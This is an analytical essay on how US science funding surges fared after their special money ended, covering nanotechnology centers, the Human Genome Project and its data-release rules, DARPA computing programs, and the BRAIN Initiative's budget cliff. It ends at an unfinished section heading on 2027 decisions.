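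The survival rate also leaves out centers that never completed their awards. Mervis reported in *Ruckus Over NSF Grant Reversal* that NSF withdrew support from two early centers. By 2009 NSF had made 54 awards, of which 15 were still active and 33 were complete, leaving six unaccounted for. If all six centers closed early, the survival rate would be 27 out of 39, or 69 percent.

*Status of ERCs by Year*, a more recent count by the ERC Association, found that about 77 percent of the 57 centers that had completed their awards by June 2025 were still self-sustaining, compared with about 78 percent of 54 centers the previous August. Centers join this group when they complete their awards, so the overall rate can stay steady even as older centers close.

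A "self-sustaining" center can still depend on public money. In a small 2005 survey that Williams and Lewis describe, seven of eight centers got most of their support from sources other than their university or industry. Many had presumably found other government grants. Without a comparison to university centers that never had such an award, we can't tell how much ten years of NSF support improved these centers' chances of lasting.

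### Which parts of nanotechnology lasted

Nanotechnology's methods lasted best. The fastest-growing topics that Wang and colleagues identified were mostly in batteries, other energy technologies and materials one or a few atoms thick. Quantum researchers also use the nanotechnology facilities, though the National Academies counted quantum papers only if they used a "nano" word. The equipment has lasted too, but without enough money to keep it up to date.

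The "nano" label has survived. By 2013 fewer researchers were presenting their ideas as "nano," yet the share of papers with such words kept rising. Scientists may now use the word more to describe a particle or a film than to claim membership in a field, which could explain both trends.

It is harder to judge whether the community lasted, because none of these studies followed the same authors over time. New people clearly kept publishing on the subject, but a battery chemist and a cancer researcher who both use nanoparticles may have little reason to read each other's work.

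Except for the journals, dedicated institutions are the weakest part. American universities offer few degrees in nanotechnology, and students usually learn it while studying chemistry, physics or engineering. The 2003 law created no new funding agency. In 2023 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology recommended ending that law or substantially revising it, partly because the field had matured. The National Academies opposed ending it, and proposed emphasizing shared equipment and renaming the program the National Nanotechnology Infrastructure.

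They also warned that nanotechnology funding is especially vulnerable because no single agency or discipline will defend it. A chemist who depends on a nanotechnology facility will probably lobby for chemistry first. The spread of the methods has left fewer people with a strong interest in paying for shared instruments.

It is also uncertain how much of this the surge caused. Chemists and physicists were working at this scale before 2000, and Chinese laboratories would probably have expanded without an American program. The surge's effect is clearest in the shared facilities, since universities seldom buy such expensive equipment for outsiders to use.

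## The Human Genome Project and the field it left

The Human Genome Project had its own agency and a clear end point, both of which nanotechnology lacked. Its goal was to sequence the three billion bases, or letters, in human DNA. According to the NIH genome institute (NHGRI, 2003), scientists met the project's goals two and a half years early and for about 10 percent less than the expected $3 billion, in 1991 dollars.

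The best-supported explanation for the project's lasting usefulness is that its scientists gave the data away. Public money probably helped mainly by getting the sequence sooner and keeping it free, since companies and cheaper machines would have produced much of it eventually.

### How the project won over its critics

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed the first serious plan for a human genome project in 1984. He wanted a project grand enough to recover a $36 million gift that had fallen through when plans for a telescope changed. Cook-Deegan (1991), in *The Human Genome Project*, reports that no donor came forward, but that Charles DeLisi, an official at the Department of Energy, took up a similar idea in 1985 and had a budget agreed with the White House a year later. NIH's director, James Wyngaarden, thought this was "like the National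 Bureau of Standards proposing to build the B-2 bomber."

Many biologists disliked the idea no matter who ran it. At a meeting in June 1986, the Nobel laureate Walter Gilbert estimated the cost at $1 per base, or $3 billion. The geneticist David Botstein warned that researchers would become "indentured" to mindless sequencing, and the audience applauded. Opponents feared that a huge project would take money from small laboratories whose scientists chose their own questions. Others doubted the value of the sequence itself. Davis pointed out in *Yes: It Bureaucratizes, Politicizes Research* that more than 95 percent of the genome had no known function. Biochemists were still sending NIH protest letters in February 1990, and NHGRI keeps those letters in its archive.

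A National Research Council committee did the most to change minds. Its chairman, Bruce Alberts, had written against large targeted projects in biology, and its members included skeptics such as Botstein and Shirley Tilghman. They came to support the project after redefining it. Scientists would map the chromosomes, study simpler organisms and develop cheaper methods before sequencing human DNA in bulk. Small laboratories hunting for disease genes could use the maps right away. In 1988 the committee recommended $200 million a year for 15 years.

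The government took seven years to reach that level. The Department of Energy's *Budget* page gives the combined spending of the two agencies, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Total | Year | Total | Year | Total | Year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 28 | 1992 | 164 | 1996 | 243 | 2000 | 361 |
| 1989 | 47 | 1993 | 169 | 1997 | 267 | 2001 | 395 |
| 1990 | 87 | 1994 | 190 | 1998 | 304 | 2002 | 434 |
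| 1991 | 135 | 1995 | 223 | 1999 | 316 | 2003 | 437 |

This adds up to about $3.8 billion before adjusting for inflation. Spending tripled between 1988 and 1990, but from a very low base, and after 1991 it grew by about 10 percent a year. Laboratories therefore had more time to adjust than they did during the NIH doubling. Sequencing human DNA took only a small part of the money. The rest paid for work on other organisms, new technology, computing and ethics.

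### Whether the money was new

Supporters promised that the project would not take money from other biology. NIH received its first $17.2 million for genome research in 1988, and its staff privately estimated that $5 million of this came out of existing funds. The rest was "new," but Cook-Deegan doubts that this means much, because Congress largely let Wyngaarden set NIH's priorities and would probably have given the agency the same money without a genome project. If so, nearly all of the money came at the expense of other medical research, even though most of it had never been in another program's budget.

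The critics were therefore right that the project had a cost, which Cook-Deegan estimates at several hundred ordinary grants. But that was too little to leave small laboratories in general short of money. NIH's spending on the project was less than 1 percent of the agency's budget in 1990, about 1.6 percent in 1998 and 1.4 percent in 2003. That percentage fell after 1998 because the rest of NIH's budget grew faster.

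### A product that anyone could count

It is easier to check how many bases a laboratory has sequenced than whether it understands a disease. In 1997 the project's scientists agreed that a finished sequence could have no more than one error in 10,000 bases, and they planned to exchange raw data so that laboratories could look for one another's mistakes. They also let each laboratory reserve only about three times as much of the genome as it had released the year before (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018, *The Bermuda Triangle*), so a laboratory that promised too much would be found out within a year.

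The count also helped officials plan. According to the Department of Energy, they replaced the first five-year plan in 1993, two years early, because work was going faster than expected. Officials probably could not have managed a vaguer project so closely, though this doesn't prove that one would have failed.

Falling costs gave other scientists a reason to keep using the methods. In the early 1970s, two skilled researchers needed two years to sequence 24 bases. Medical Xpress (2016) reported that the newest machines could sequence a whole genome for about $1,000, or roughly three million bases per dollar. Falling costs may have done more than anything else to make genomics last, but much of the drop came after 2003, when companies introduced new kinds of machines.

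### The Bermuda rules

Until 1996, American genome scientists had six months to release their data. That February, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to plan the sequencing of human DNA. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who were sequencing a worm's DNA, proposed that large laboratories post every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 bases online, preferably every day. Finished sequence would go to public databases immediately.

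Worm researchers already shared data this way because it helped them find errors and avoid duplicating work. In human genetics, sharing also made it harder to patent genes whose function nobody knew, since an inventor generally cannot patent what is already public. And it kept the few laboratories with large grants from exploiting the data before everyone else.

Maynard Olson, a leading genome scientist, boycotted the meeting. He argued that a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to tell whether its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who later led the rival company Celera, also objected to requiring every laboratory to release data daily. Many could not, and in 1997 some were releasing data only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that the rules were partly aspirational.

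The rules on rapid release still had force because NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing and wrote the rules into their grants. When Germany's research ministry planned to give a group of companies three months of privileged access, American officials warned that this would exclude the German program from the project. The ministry suspended the arrangement.

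Biologists used the data. Thomas Caskey, a geneticist who attended the meeting, recalled that nearly every cell biologist he knew began the day by checking the latest entries. But to learn whether free access changed what scientists discovered, we need to compare it with restricted access.

### What happened to the genes that Celera restricted

Celera made that comparison possible when it published an incomplete draft of the genome in 2001 and restricted the use of genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Academics could study these genes for free, but companies had to pay for the data and negotiate a license for any product. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, which it had done for all of Celera's genes by the end of 2003.

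Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared these genes with others that entered the public domain in 2001:

| | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of genes | 1,682 | 2,851 |
| Publications per gene, 2001–2009 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| At least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Used in a diagnostic test by 2009 | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These differences exaggerate the effect of the restrictions. The public project had targeted medically important genes first, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Scientists had published less about them even before 2001.

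Williams dealt with this problem in two further tests. She first followed each gene over time and found that Celera's restrictions were associated with 0.11 fewer publications per gene per year, compared with an average of 0.24. She then compared the 1,047 Celera genes that became public in 2002 with the 635 that became public in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which group a gene would be in, so the extra year of restriction was close to random. Scientists were soon publishing about both groups at similar rates, but the genes released later remained about a year behind in known links to traits and diseases through at least 2009.

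Williams sums up the loss as 20 to 30 percent of later research and product development, but her individual estimates vary more. When she compared Celera genes with public ones and allowed for earlier publications, the reductions ranged from about 12 percent for publications to 35 percent for links to traits. Some of the missing research may have moved to unrestricted genes, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller than the loss for Celera genes.

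The study is strong evidence for making data free to use. It is weaker evidence for daily release, because Williams did not compare genes released overnight with genes released after six months. The old six-month policy might have worked just as well.

### Fewer and larger sequencing centers

In 1990 NIH planned to support 10 to 20 genome centers. When it began testing large-scale human sequencing in 1996, it funded six, giving them $60 million over three years, according to BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996). In 1999 it made large awards to three of them: the Whitehead Institute at MIT, Washington University in St. Louis and Baylor College of Medicine. MIT News reported that reviewers had considered only the pilots that had finished at least 15 million bases by the previous December.

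The same three centers remained the largest recipients. Anderson reported in *NHGRI awards $163 million* that five centers shared that sum for fiscal 2004. A list from the J. Craig Venter Institute shows that $143 million of it went to the Broad Institute, which had taken over Whitehead's sequencing, and to Washington University and Baylor. By 2007 these three were the only large centers that NHGRI supported, and they shared about $117 million. In 2011 they received about $86 million, and NHGRI planned to reduce their basic funding gradually.

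Some of the laboratories that dropped out stayed in genomics. Venter and Mark Adams led one of the six pilots, at The Institute for Genomic Research, and then both went to Celera. The institute received part of a $10 million award in 2004 but was not among the three large centers in 2007. Stanford and the University of Washington, which ran two of the other pilots, were not on the 2004 list of awards. The Department of Energy combined its sequencing in a Joint Genome Institute in 1997.

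Small laboratories had feared this concentration, but it did them less harm than they expected. Sequencing became cheaper in large centers, and the Bermuda rules made the results available to everyone else. A biologist who lost the chance to run a sequencing center could still study any gene in the database.

### A permanent institute, training and ethics

NIH created a separate genome center in October 1989 and later made it a full institute. The institute could keep paying for sequencing after 2003 without persuading Congress to start a new program. Adjusted for inflation in research prices, the institute's 2026 budget is only slightly less than the $373 million that NIH spent on the project in the project's last year. At first, having a separate budget was also a disadvantage because it was easy to spot. During negotiations over the 1990 budget, one proposal would have moved $12 million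 from the genome budget to programs for homeless people.

NHGRI also funds training. Cook-Deegan expected genome research methods to reach industry best through people trained in the field. That is plausible, but training grants alone do not show that the trainees would otherwise have chosen another field.

James Watson, the first head of the NIH program, announced in 1988 that it would spend some of its money on studying the ethical and social effects of genetics. The share began at 3 percent and rose to 5 percent in 1992. The evidence that this spending mattered mostly concerns political support for the project. Senators worried about genetic discrimination, and at a 1989 hearing Al Gore pressed the Department of Energy to match NIH's commitment. An aide to another senator had wanted assurance that NIH would address such questions, and the program might have been in jeopardy without that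 assurance. The ethics money probably helped protect the project in its early years, but is much harder to link to the growth of genomics after 2003.

### The claim of a 141-fold return

The research organization Battelle estimated in 2011 that the project had generated $796 billion in economic output by 2010, or $141 for every dollar invested. Politicians often repeated the figure. Battelle had counted the activity of the American genomics industry and its suppliers, plus the money that employees spent. A foundation set up by Life Technologies, which sold sequencing machines, paid for the study.

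The total measures the size of an industry, not the benefit of the project. Suppose a university uses a federal grant to buy a $500,000 sequencing machine. Battelle's method counts the sale as output, although taxpayers paid for it. If the university had spent the money on a microscope instead, output would have risen by a similar amount. The method also credits the project with companies and products that might have existed without it.

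The ratio also depends on what counts as the investment. In a 2013 update, Battelle included federal genomics spending from after the project, and the return fell to $65 per dollar even though the estimated output had risen to $965 billion. Neither number is a return in the investor's sense, and both leave out benefits without a price, such as a patient's better health.

### What would have happened without the surge

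DeLisi's deputy, David Smith, predicted in 1985 that critics would call the project drudgery. DeLisi replied that biologists would do the drudgery anyway, and that the question was whether to spread it over 30 years or finish it in 10. Botstein similarly estimated for the National Research Council that $200 million a year would complete the work by 2000 and $50 million a year by 2025.

The slower date was probably too pessimistic, because sequencing machines were improving without the project. Scientists at Caltech began developing an automated sequencer in 1980 with private money, and Japan started its own effort in 1981. Companies also wanted the data. In 1987 Gilbert tried to start a business to sequence the genome, and in the early 1990s an American investor made Sulston and Waterston a private offer. Celera announced in May 1998 that it would sequence the genome within three years.

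Competition from Celera also sped up the public project, whose leaders responded by moving their deadline from 2005 to 2003 and promising an early draft. This is part of why the project finished ahead of schedule. But Celera's draft relied partly on public data, and the company stopped sequencing before the genome was complete, so its success doesn't show how quickly a private effort could have finished alone.

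The public project's clearest contribution was to limit private control of the genome. Celera restricted only 6 percent of known genes, for at most two years, because the public scientists were sequencing the same DNA. Without them, a company might have controlled most of it for much longer. We can't estimate from Williams's percentages how much research that would have prevented, because scientists in her study could always work on a public gene instead.

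### What other fields could not copy

The managers of a program to find out how the brain stores memories could not divide the problem into three billion equal pieces, limit each laboratory's claims to three times last year's output, or announce a date on which the work was complete. They also could not safely choose three large centers by cost. A DNA base is equally useful whichever laboratory sequences it, but closing a laboratory that studies memory may eliminate an idea that nobody else is pursuing.

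Daily release would also be less useful, because recordings from a mouse's brain mean little without details of the experiment, whereas outside researchers can use an unfinished stretch of DNA without knowing much about who sequenced it. The program could still have a permanent office, training grants and money for ethics, though the evidence for these features is the weakest. There is good evidence for another rule it could adopt, requiring scientists to let anyone, including companies, use their results.

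## DARPA programs and what survived them

The Human Genome Project left a permanent institute that still funds genomics. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, usually ends a program after a few years and expects someone else to fund whatever worked. In computing, the people it trained and the separate technologies it funded have often found new backers, but no one took over funding for its billion-dollar attempt to combine such technologies into thinking machines.

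### How a DARPA program works

DARPA's program managers typically come from a university, a company or the armed forces for two or three years, and they have to persuade the agency's director that their goals are worth the money. Roland and Shiman recount in *Strategic Computing* (2002) that George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, expected managers to tell him what current methods could not do, what was new about the idea, and how he would know the work was making progress.

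After getting approval for a program, its manager invites proposals. The Explainable AI program, which began in 2017, was meant to help people understand the decisions of machine-learning systems. In August 2016, its manager briefed possible applicants on the test problems, the evaluation, the milestones and what teams would have to deliver (Gunning, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, 2016).

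DARPA split the computer vision research in its billion-dollar Strategic Computing program into two phases so that it could drop a weak team after two years. When a program ends, unfinished work needs another funder, such as a military service or a company.

Managers also influence who works with whom. Fuchs (2010), in *Rethinking the role of the state in technology development*, studied DARPA's microsystems office from 1992 to 2008. She argues that informal practices among program managers lasted throughout, and that observers who thought one director, Tony Tether, had destroyed what made the agency work had looked only at its culture and structure. In a later talk, *A Role for the State in Influencing the Technological Frontier?* (2015), she described managers rearranging researchers' social networks to find and influence new technical directions. Issues in Science and Technology's *Cloning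 DARPA Successfully* calls this "bottom-up governance," rather than senior officials choosing winners.

Allen Sears, who managed AI research at DARPA in the 1980s, called his lead researchers together about every six months, often at a resort. People working on speech, vision and reasoning had to report their progress to one another. According to Roland and Shiman, the researchers prepared carefully to avoid embarrassment, and a manager who was not an expert could learn a lot by watching how the other scientists reacted.

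But getting researchers to talk to each other does not make their software work together. Carnegie Mellon University was supposed to combine computer vision software from about a dozen teams, and eventually found it easier to write its own.

### The early computing office

DARPA's first computing office, opened in 1962, gave researchers much more freedom than this model suggests. Its first director, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, wanted computers to become partners in human thinking. The office supported eight university "centers of excellence," at least three of them through generous contracts renewed every three years. Most of the money went to a few places, including MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Allen Newell, an AI pioneer at Carnegie Mellon, recalled that once a grant arrived, it was "our money now to go do what we wanted with."

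Roland and Shiman describe the office as a main source of funding for American computer research through most of the 1960s and 1970s. It paid for graduate students and for early work on computer graphics and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also paid for the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet that connected its first four sites in 1969. The network's planners wanted researchers to share computing power, but e-mail became the main attraction, and most of the network's value came from uses outside its original purpose.

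This freedom did not last. In 1970 Congress barred the Defense Department from doing basic research without a direct military use. Congress repealed the rule a year later, but the department kept the policies it had adopted to comply. DARPA's funding fell in real terms until 1976, and under Heilmeier basic research dropped from about 60 percent to about 40 percent of the computing office's budget.

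The federal share of US spending on computer research fell from half in 1965 to about 15 percent in 1979, partly because the computer industry had grown so much. Companies mostly funded different kinds of research, so their money did not simply replace federal grants. The ARPANET passed to a military communications agency, and in 1989 a National Science Foundation network absorbed what was left of it.

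The office's record is the best argument for long, flexible support, but it is hard to tell how much of its success came from the funding style and how much from good timing. Computers were spreading quickly, and university computer science would have grown without DARPA. The style also relied on a few people's judgment. Licklider helped a former MIT colleague develop a large proposal, apparently reviewed it himself without outside advice, and later went to MIT to run the project. Roland and Shiman found little criticism of such arrangements, because the results were so good. A less gifted director with the same freedom could have wasted a lot of money.

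### Strategic Computing

In 1983 DARPA announced a program to build machines that could see, hear, speak and reason. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office and had helped design the internet's basic rules, wanted to improve chips, computer designs and AI software together and see what they made possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, needed products that would win support from Congress and the armed forces, so the program included a self-driving vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for the navy. Work on these products began at the same time as work on the technologies they were supposed to use.

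DARPA had planned to spend $150 million a year, but spending peaked at $132 million in 1988. By late 1987 it was funding 153 projects at 91 institutions. A year later the agency estimated that the program had helped about 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees.

The results varied widely:

| Project | Result | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Met or exceeded its goals | Military and commercial use; companies replaced DARPA's funding at MIT |
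| Naval planning | Did a 15-hour staff task in 90 minutes | The navy used it and helped pay for it |
| Army's self-driving vehicle | Averaged 14 km/h on a test road in 1987 | DARPA canceled it in 1988 |
| Navlab, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving van | Drove slowly around a city park | A later military robotics program paid for a successor |
| General-purpose expert systems | Never worked as planned | The two companies involved went back to custom work |
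| Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of processors | Showed that the design could work | Its maker filed for bankruptcy in 1994 |
| Chip-making service for universities | Let researchers test their own designs | DARPA kept paying |

Roland and Shiman reported these outcomes in a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. They never got full access to the agency's records, but they also used papers that former employees had kept at home, as well as interviews.

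They conclude that the program produced good components but no thinking machine. We should expect this when a goal depends on several uncertain advances. If a system needs five components and each independently has a 70 percent chance of working, the chance that all five work is only 17 percent, though on average three or four will. Azoulay and Li recommend top-down programs to funders who can specify what they want. DARPA could specify the army's vehicle in detail, but nobody knew how to make a computer understand the images from the vehicle's camera.

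Public demonstrations also got in the way of research on the vehicle. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built it, had to demonstrate it on fixed dates, so its engineers avoided risky new software. The army never showed much interest, and one officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white. The project's first phase cost over $13 million. Carnegie Mellon had offered to build two experimental vans for less than $1.2 million, though DARPA paid for only one. The university kept improving its vehicles after the army project ended, and had five by 1995.

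Some insiders blame budget cuts for the program's failures, but in 1986 the cuts fell mainly on computer design. Its budget dropped from a planned level of about $40 million to less than $25 million, while AI lost only $1.7 million of a planned $21.5 million. Computer design still made some of the program's clearest progress, while general expert systems and vision fell short. The cuts delayed faster computers that the vehicle was supposed to use, but Roland and Shiman found that extra computing power helped vision less than any other area of AI.

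Timing is a better explanation. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the history, argues that many of the goals were premature. Neural networks trained on huge image collections later solved much of what the vision teams could not solve, using far more data and computing power than anyone had in the 1980s. But this was harder to see at the time. Kahn thought that chips, computer designs and AI were all ready for rapid progress, and he was largely right about the first two.

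### What caused the AI winter

In the late 1980s, investors and officials lost confidence in AI and funding fell, in what became known as an "AI winter." The evidence suggests that products failed first and government cuts then made things worse.

Much of the commercial excitement had been about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Many ran on expensive computers built for the programming language LISP. The market for these computers collapsed when ordinary workstations became more powerful. Start-ups also failed to deliver products as quickly as investors expected. Roland and Shiman trace the trouble to this commercial AI business rather than to DARPA.

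Spending on AI in DARPA's Strategic Computing program rose from $19.8 million in 1986 to $22.9 million in 1987. Jacob Schwartz, a computer scientist who doubted that expert systems rested on any general principles, took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987. He likened the pursuit of AI using existing ideas to rowing to the moon, which would fail however many rowers DARPA hired. By 1989, the office's total budget for AI and robotics had fallen from $47 million to less than $31 million.

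The cuts also did damage. Schwartz made it clear to Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, the two companies building general-purpose expert systems, that DARPA would not renew their contracts. IntelliCorp's lead researcher left for Stanford in October 1987, looking for steadier funding, and the rest of the team worked on separate pieces that never fitted together. Teknowledge closed its research division when its contract ran out. But both companies were already struggling to build what they had promised, so more money might only have delayed the disappointment.

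DARPA may have contributed to the earlier boom. It bought LISP machines for researchers just as the field was turning to workstations, and its contracts encouraged start-ups to attempt products they could not finish. A funder that helps create a market can make the later crash worse even if it never cuts its budget.

The winter was also milder in some places than the name suggests. Schwartz raised funding for speech recognition and Navlab, and he started a program on neural networks, which Strategic Computing had mostly ignored. The US Commerce Department put the world market for AI systems at about $900 million in 1994. Much of the work continued under other names, because engineers often stopped calling a method AI once they had put it into a working product.

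This account is based mainly on one agency's history. It cannot show how much funding other governments or private investors cut, or whether they were reacting to DARPA or to the same bad products.

### The driving contests

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles with public races in 2004, 2005 and 2007. It offered only a prize for the first two, so teams had to find their own sponsors. No vehicle finished the desert course in 2004. Stanford won the following year, and Carnegie Mellon won the 2007 race, held on mock city streets.

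Carnegie Mellon's entry can be traced to Strategic Computing. Its team leader, William Whittaker, also ran the laboratory that had converted the Navlab van in the 1980s. The army's vehicle had not led to a product, but the university had kept people who knew how to build such machines.

After the races, Google had the money to hire people from the teams. It started a self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team, and hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon's. The project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers without a driver. TechTalks' *Inside DARPA’s effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019) credits the 2004 contest with setting the stage for modern self-driving cars.

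That seems fair, although the contests built on existing expertise and probably did more to show employers which teams were good than to create new expertise. Google might have found the same engineers without a race, but it would have had less reason to believe they could succeed.

### Explainable AI

DARPA planned the Explainable AI program in 2015 and funded research from 2017 to 2021. The program was meant to help people who use AI systems. Gunning's 2017 update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists questions a user might ask, such as "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

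In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha divide the problem into building more explainable models, designing good ways to present explanations, and understanding what people need from an explanation. The teams developing the systems worked on the first two. Their test problems were to explain how a system classified events in images and other data, or why an autonomous system made certain decisions in simulated missions.

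DARPA wanted the software from its explainable AI program to outlast the funding. In its call for proposals, quoted in *DARPA accepting proposals for explainable AI*, it asked for a final software library that defense agencies or companies could develop further. This resembles the genome project's decision to give away its data, but software is harder to keep useful. A DNA sequence from 2003 is still readable, while a tool written for 2018 neural networks may need a lot of work before it can explain a much larger model.

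The program's subject is close to what researchers now call interpretability, but the aims differ. Much interpretability research tries to find out what happens inside a neural network, often so that developers can check the network for dangerous behavior. An explanation can satisfy a user and still be wrong about the network. For example, a loan officer may accept the explanation that an AI system rejected an applicant for low income when the system actually relied on the applicant's address. DARPA's work on what users need is therefore less useful for finding hidden problems than its work on the models themselves.

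*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, reviews what succeeded and what failed in the program. Gunning had managed it, so the review is a better guide to what DARPA wanted than to how much DARPA influenced the field. AI companies now fund a good deal of interpretability research, but they have their own reasons to understand their products and might have funded it without DARPA's program. Measuring DARPA's influence would require following the funded researchers and comparing them with similar applicants who were not funded.

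### The programs nobody remembers

People who want to copy DARPA usually point to the internet or self-driving cars, which are successes from a much larger number of programs. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail, though this figure is rough and depends on what counts as failure. They also note that DARPA's directors leave out Strategic Computing when they list the agency's achievements for Congress.

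This makes it hard to learn why the successful programs succeeded. Suppose DARPA runs 100 programs, all with independent managers and strict milestones, and 15 succeed. Someone who studies only those 15 will find independent managers and strict milestones every time, and may conclude that these caused the success, even though the 85 failures had them too.

The model can be worthwhile despite a high failure rate. If all 100 programs cost the same and the failures are worth nothing, the agency breaks even when the average success is worth about seven times what it cost. The internet alone could justify many failures. But at these odds, a funder that can afford only three programs has about a 61 percent chance of having no successes, so it has much less reason to copy an agency that can afford hundreds.

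Comparisons with cheaper research have the same problem. Bowen, in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, points out that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no funding while DARPA was spending heavily on AI, and wonders what might have happened if the agency had supported networking instead. But the web ran on the internet, which DARPA had spent years developing, and few people remember the other inexpensive projects of that time. A fairer test would take every program DARPA started in a given year, including the failures, and check twenty years later which of their people were still active and which of their methods were still in use.

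## The BRAIN Initiative and the National Quantum Initiative today

Two of the surges are too recent for a twenty-year retrospective. The BRAIN Initiative's temporary money ran out at the end of September 2026, and Congress has not decided how much of it to replace. The National Quantum Initiative's main spending authorizations lapsed in 2023, but federal agencies have kept funding the research, and companies have raised large sums of their own. BRAIN will probably show sooner whether a field can outlast its special funding.

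### A temporary supplement that replaced permanent money

Congress has funded BRAIN in two ways. Base funding comes through the regular budgets of ten NIH institutes, and Congress sets it every year. The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law, added a supplement for fiscal years 2017 to 2026 and fixed each year's amount in advance. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the NIH BRAIN Initiative and, for 2026, from *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. The last column shows what the program would have had if Congress had kept the base at its 2022 level.

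| Fiscal year | Base | Cures Act | Total | Total with the 2022 base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 468 | 152 | 620 | 620 |
| 2023 | 230 | 450 | 680 | 918 |
| 2024 | 230 | 172 | 402 | 640 |
| 2025 | 230 | 91 | 321 | 559 |
| 2026 | 234 | 195 | 429 | 663 |
| 2027 | Not settled | 0 | Not settled | 468 |

In 2023 the supplement tripled, and Congress cut the base by $238 million, or about half. BRAIN's total budget still grew by $60 million that year. In 2024 the supplement shrank by $278 million, as scheduled, and Congress left the base where it was, so BRAIN lost 41 percent of its budget in one year. If Congress had not cut the base in 2023, BRAIN would still have lost $278 million in 2024, but its budget would have been larger than in 2022.

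Congress might never have agreed to spend $918 million in 2023, so the last column is not a realistic alternative for that year. But it helps explain why the funding drop in 2027 is so steep. With the present base, the end of the Cures money leaves BRAIN with $234 million, about a third of the 2023 peak, instead of the $468 million it would have had with the old base.

The schedule for the Cures money had been public since 2016. Alice Luo Clayton, a former adviser to the program, says in The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* that the end of the money was no surprise. But scientists could not predict whether Congress would raise the program's base funding to make up for it.

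Askham (2025), in *U.S. BRAIN Initiative set to lose $81 million this year*, quotes an estimate by the neuroscientist Cory Miller that the cuts would add up to roughly $1 billion by 2026. The total depends on which year's budget is the baseline. BRAIN would have had about $890 million more over the three years if its budget had stayed at the 2023 peak, or about $710 million more if it had stayed at the 2022 level.

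### How the cuts reached scientists

Congress did not finish the fiscal 2024 budget until March 2024, almost halfway through the fiscal year. BRAIN kept paying for existing grants, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists reeling from past cuts advocate for more BRAIN Initiative funding*, so new applicants bore the loss. The program canceled eight funding calls with 2024 deadlines, as The Transmitter's *Future of BRAIN Initiative funding remains unclear* reports. Some of those applicants could apply for an ordinary NIH grant instead, but Michael Dickinson, a bioengineer at Caltech, pointed out that many BRAIN projects are large collaborations that may not fit another program.

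Groups lobbying for more BRAIN funding told Congress in April 2025 that the program had funded half of its proposals in 2024, and they predicted that it would fund fewer than a fifth in 2025 if its base funding stayed flat. The 2024 rate is surprisingly high, given that the budget fell by 41 percent that year. The canceled calls may partly explain it, because calls that never opened drew no applications and so could not lower the success rate.

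NIH may publish better figures. A House committee has told it to publish ten years of success rates for each institute and type of grant, according to *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) by COSSA, an association of social science organizations. Rates listed by institute might still not show BRAIN separately.

### Paying for several years at once

A change in how NIH pays for grants also affected scientists across neuroscience. The agency usually pays for one year at a time, but in 2025 it paid for several years of some grants upfront. The Transmitter reports that this contributed to a 37 percent fall in the number of neuroscience grants NIH awarded that year.

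Suppose an agency has $100 million a year and makes five-year grants worth $500,000 a year each. In normal times it makes 40 new grants a year. Older grants take $80 million of the budget, and the first year of the new ones takes the other $20 million. If the agency decides to pay for all five years of every new grant at once, each costs $2.5 million immediately:

| Year of the new policy | Owed on older grants | Left for new grants | New grants |
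|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 million | $20 million | 8 |
| 2 | $60 million | $40 million | 16 |
| 3 | $40 million | $60 million | 24 |
| 4 | $20 million | $80 million | 32 |
| 5 | None | $100 million | 40 |

The agency makes 80 fewer grants over four years and then returns to its old pace. Even paying in full for just one new grant in seven would cut the number of new grants in this example by about 36 percent in the first year. We can't conclude from this that NIH paid for one in seven this way, because staff losses and slow payments also disrupted its work in 2025.

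Jeremy Berg, a former director of an NIH institute, called the policy "sort of a de facto way of cutting the NIH." That is a fair description of the first few years. The number of new grants should recover later, unless Congress reacts to the agency's smaller future commitments by cutting its budget. The policy also helps a BRAIN laboratory that received all its money in 2026, since it does not have to worry about 2027. It hurts scientists who need a grant during the lean years, and many of them will be young and applying for their first.

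The 2026 budget law allowed NIH to keep paying for grants this way at the 2025 level. The House's 2027 bill would remove those limits, according to AAMC's *House Subcommittee Advances FY 2027 HHS Spending Bill*.

BRAIN has kept issuing targeted calls. On August 31, 2026, it offered about $1 million a year to teams of three to six investigators who study brain circuits. They had 38 days to apply, according to The Transmitter's *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026), and one former grant recipient called such a timeline "crazy." Just writing a proposal can take that long, so the deadline favors groups that already work together over investigators who still need to find partners.

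### What Congress has decided for 2027

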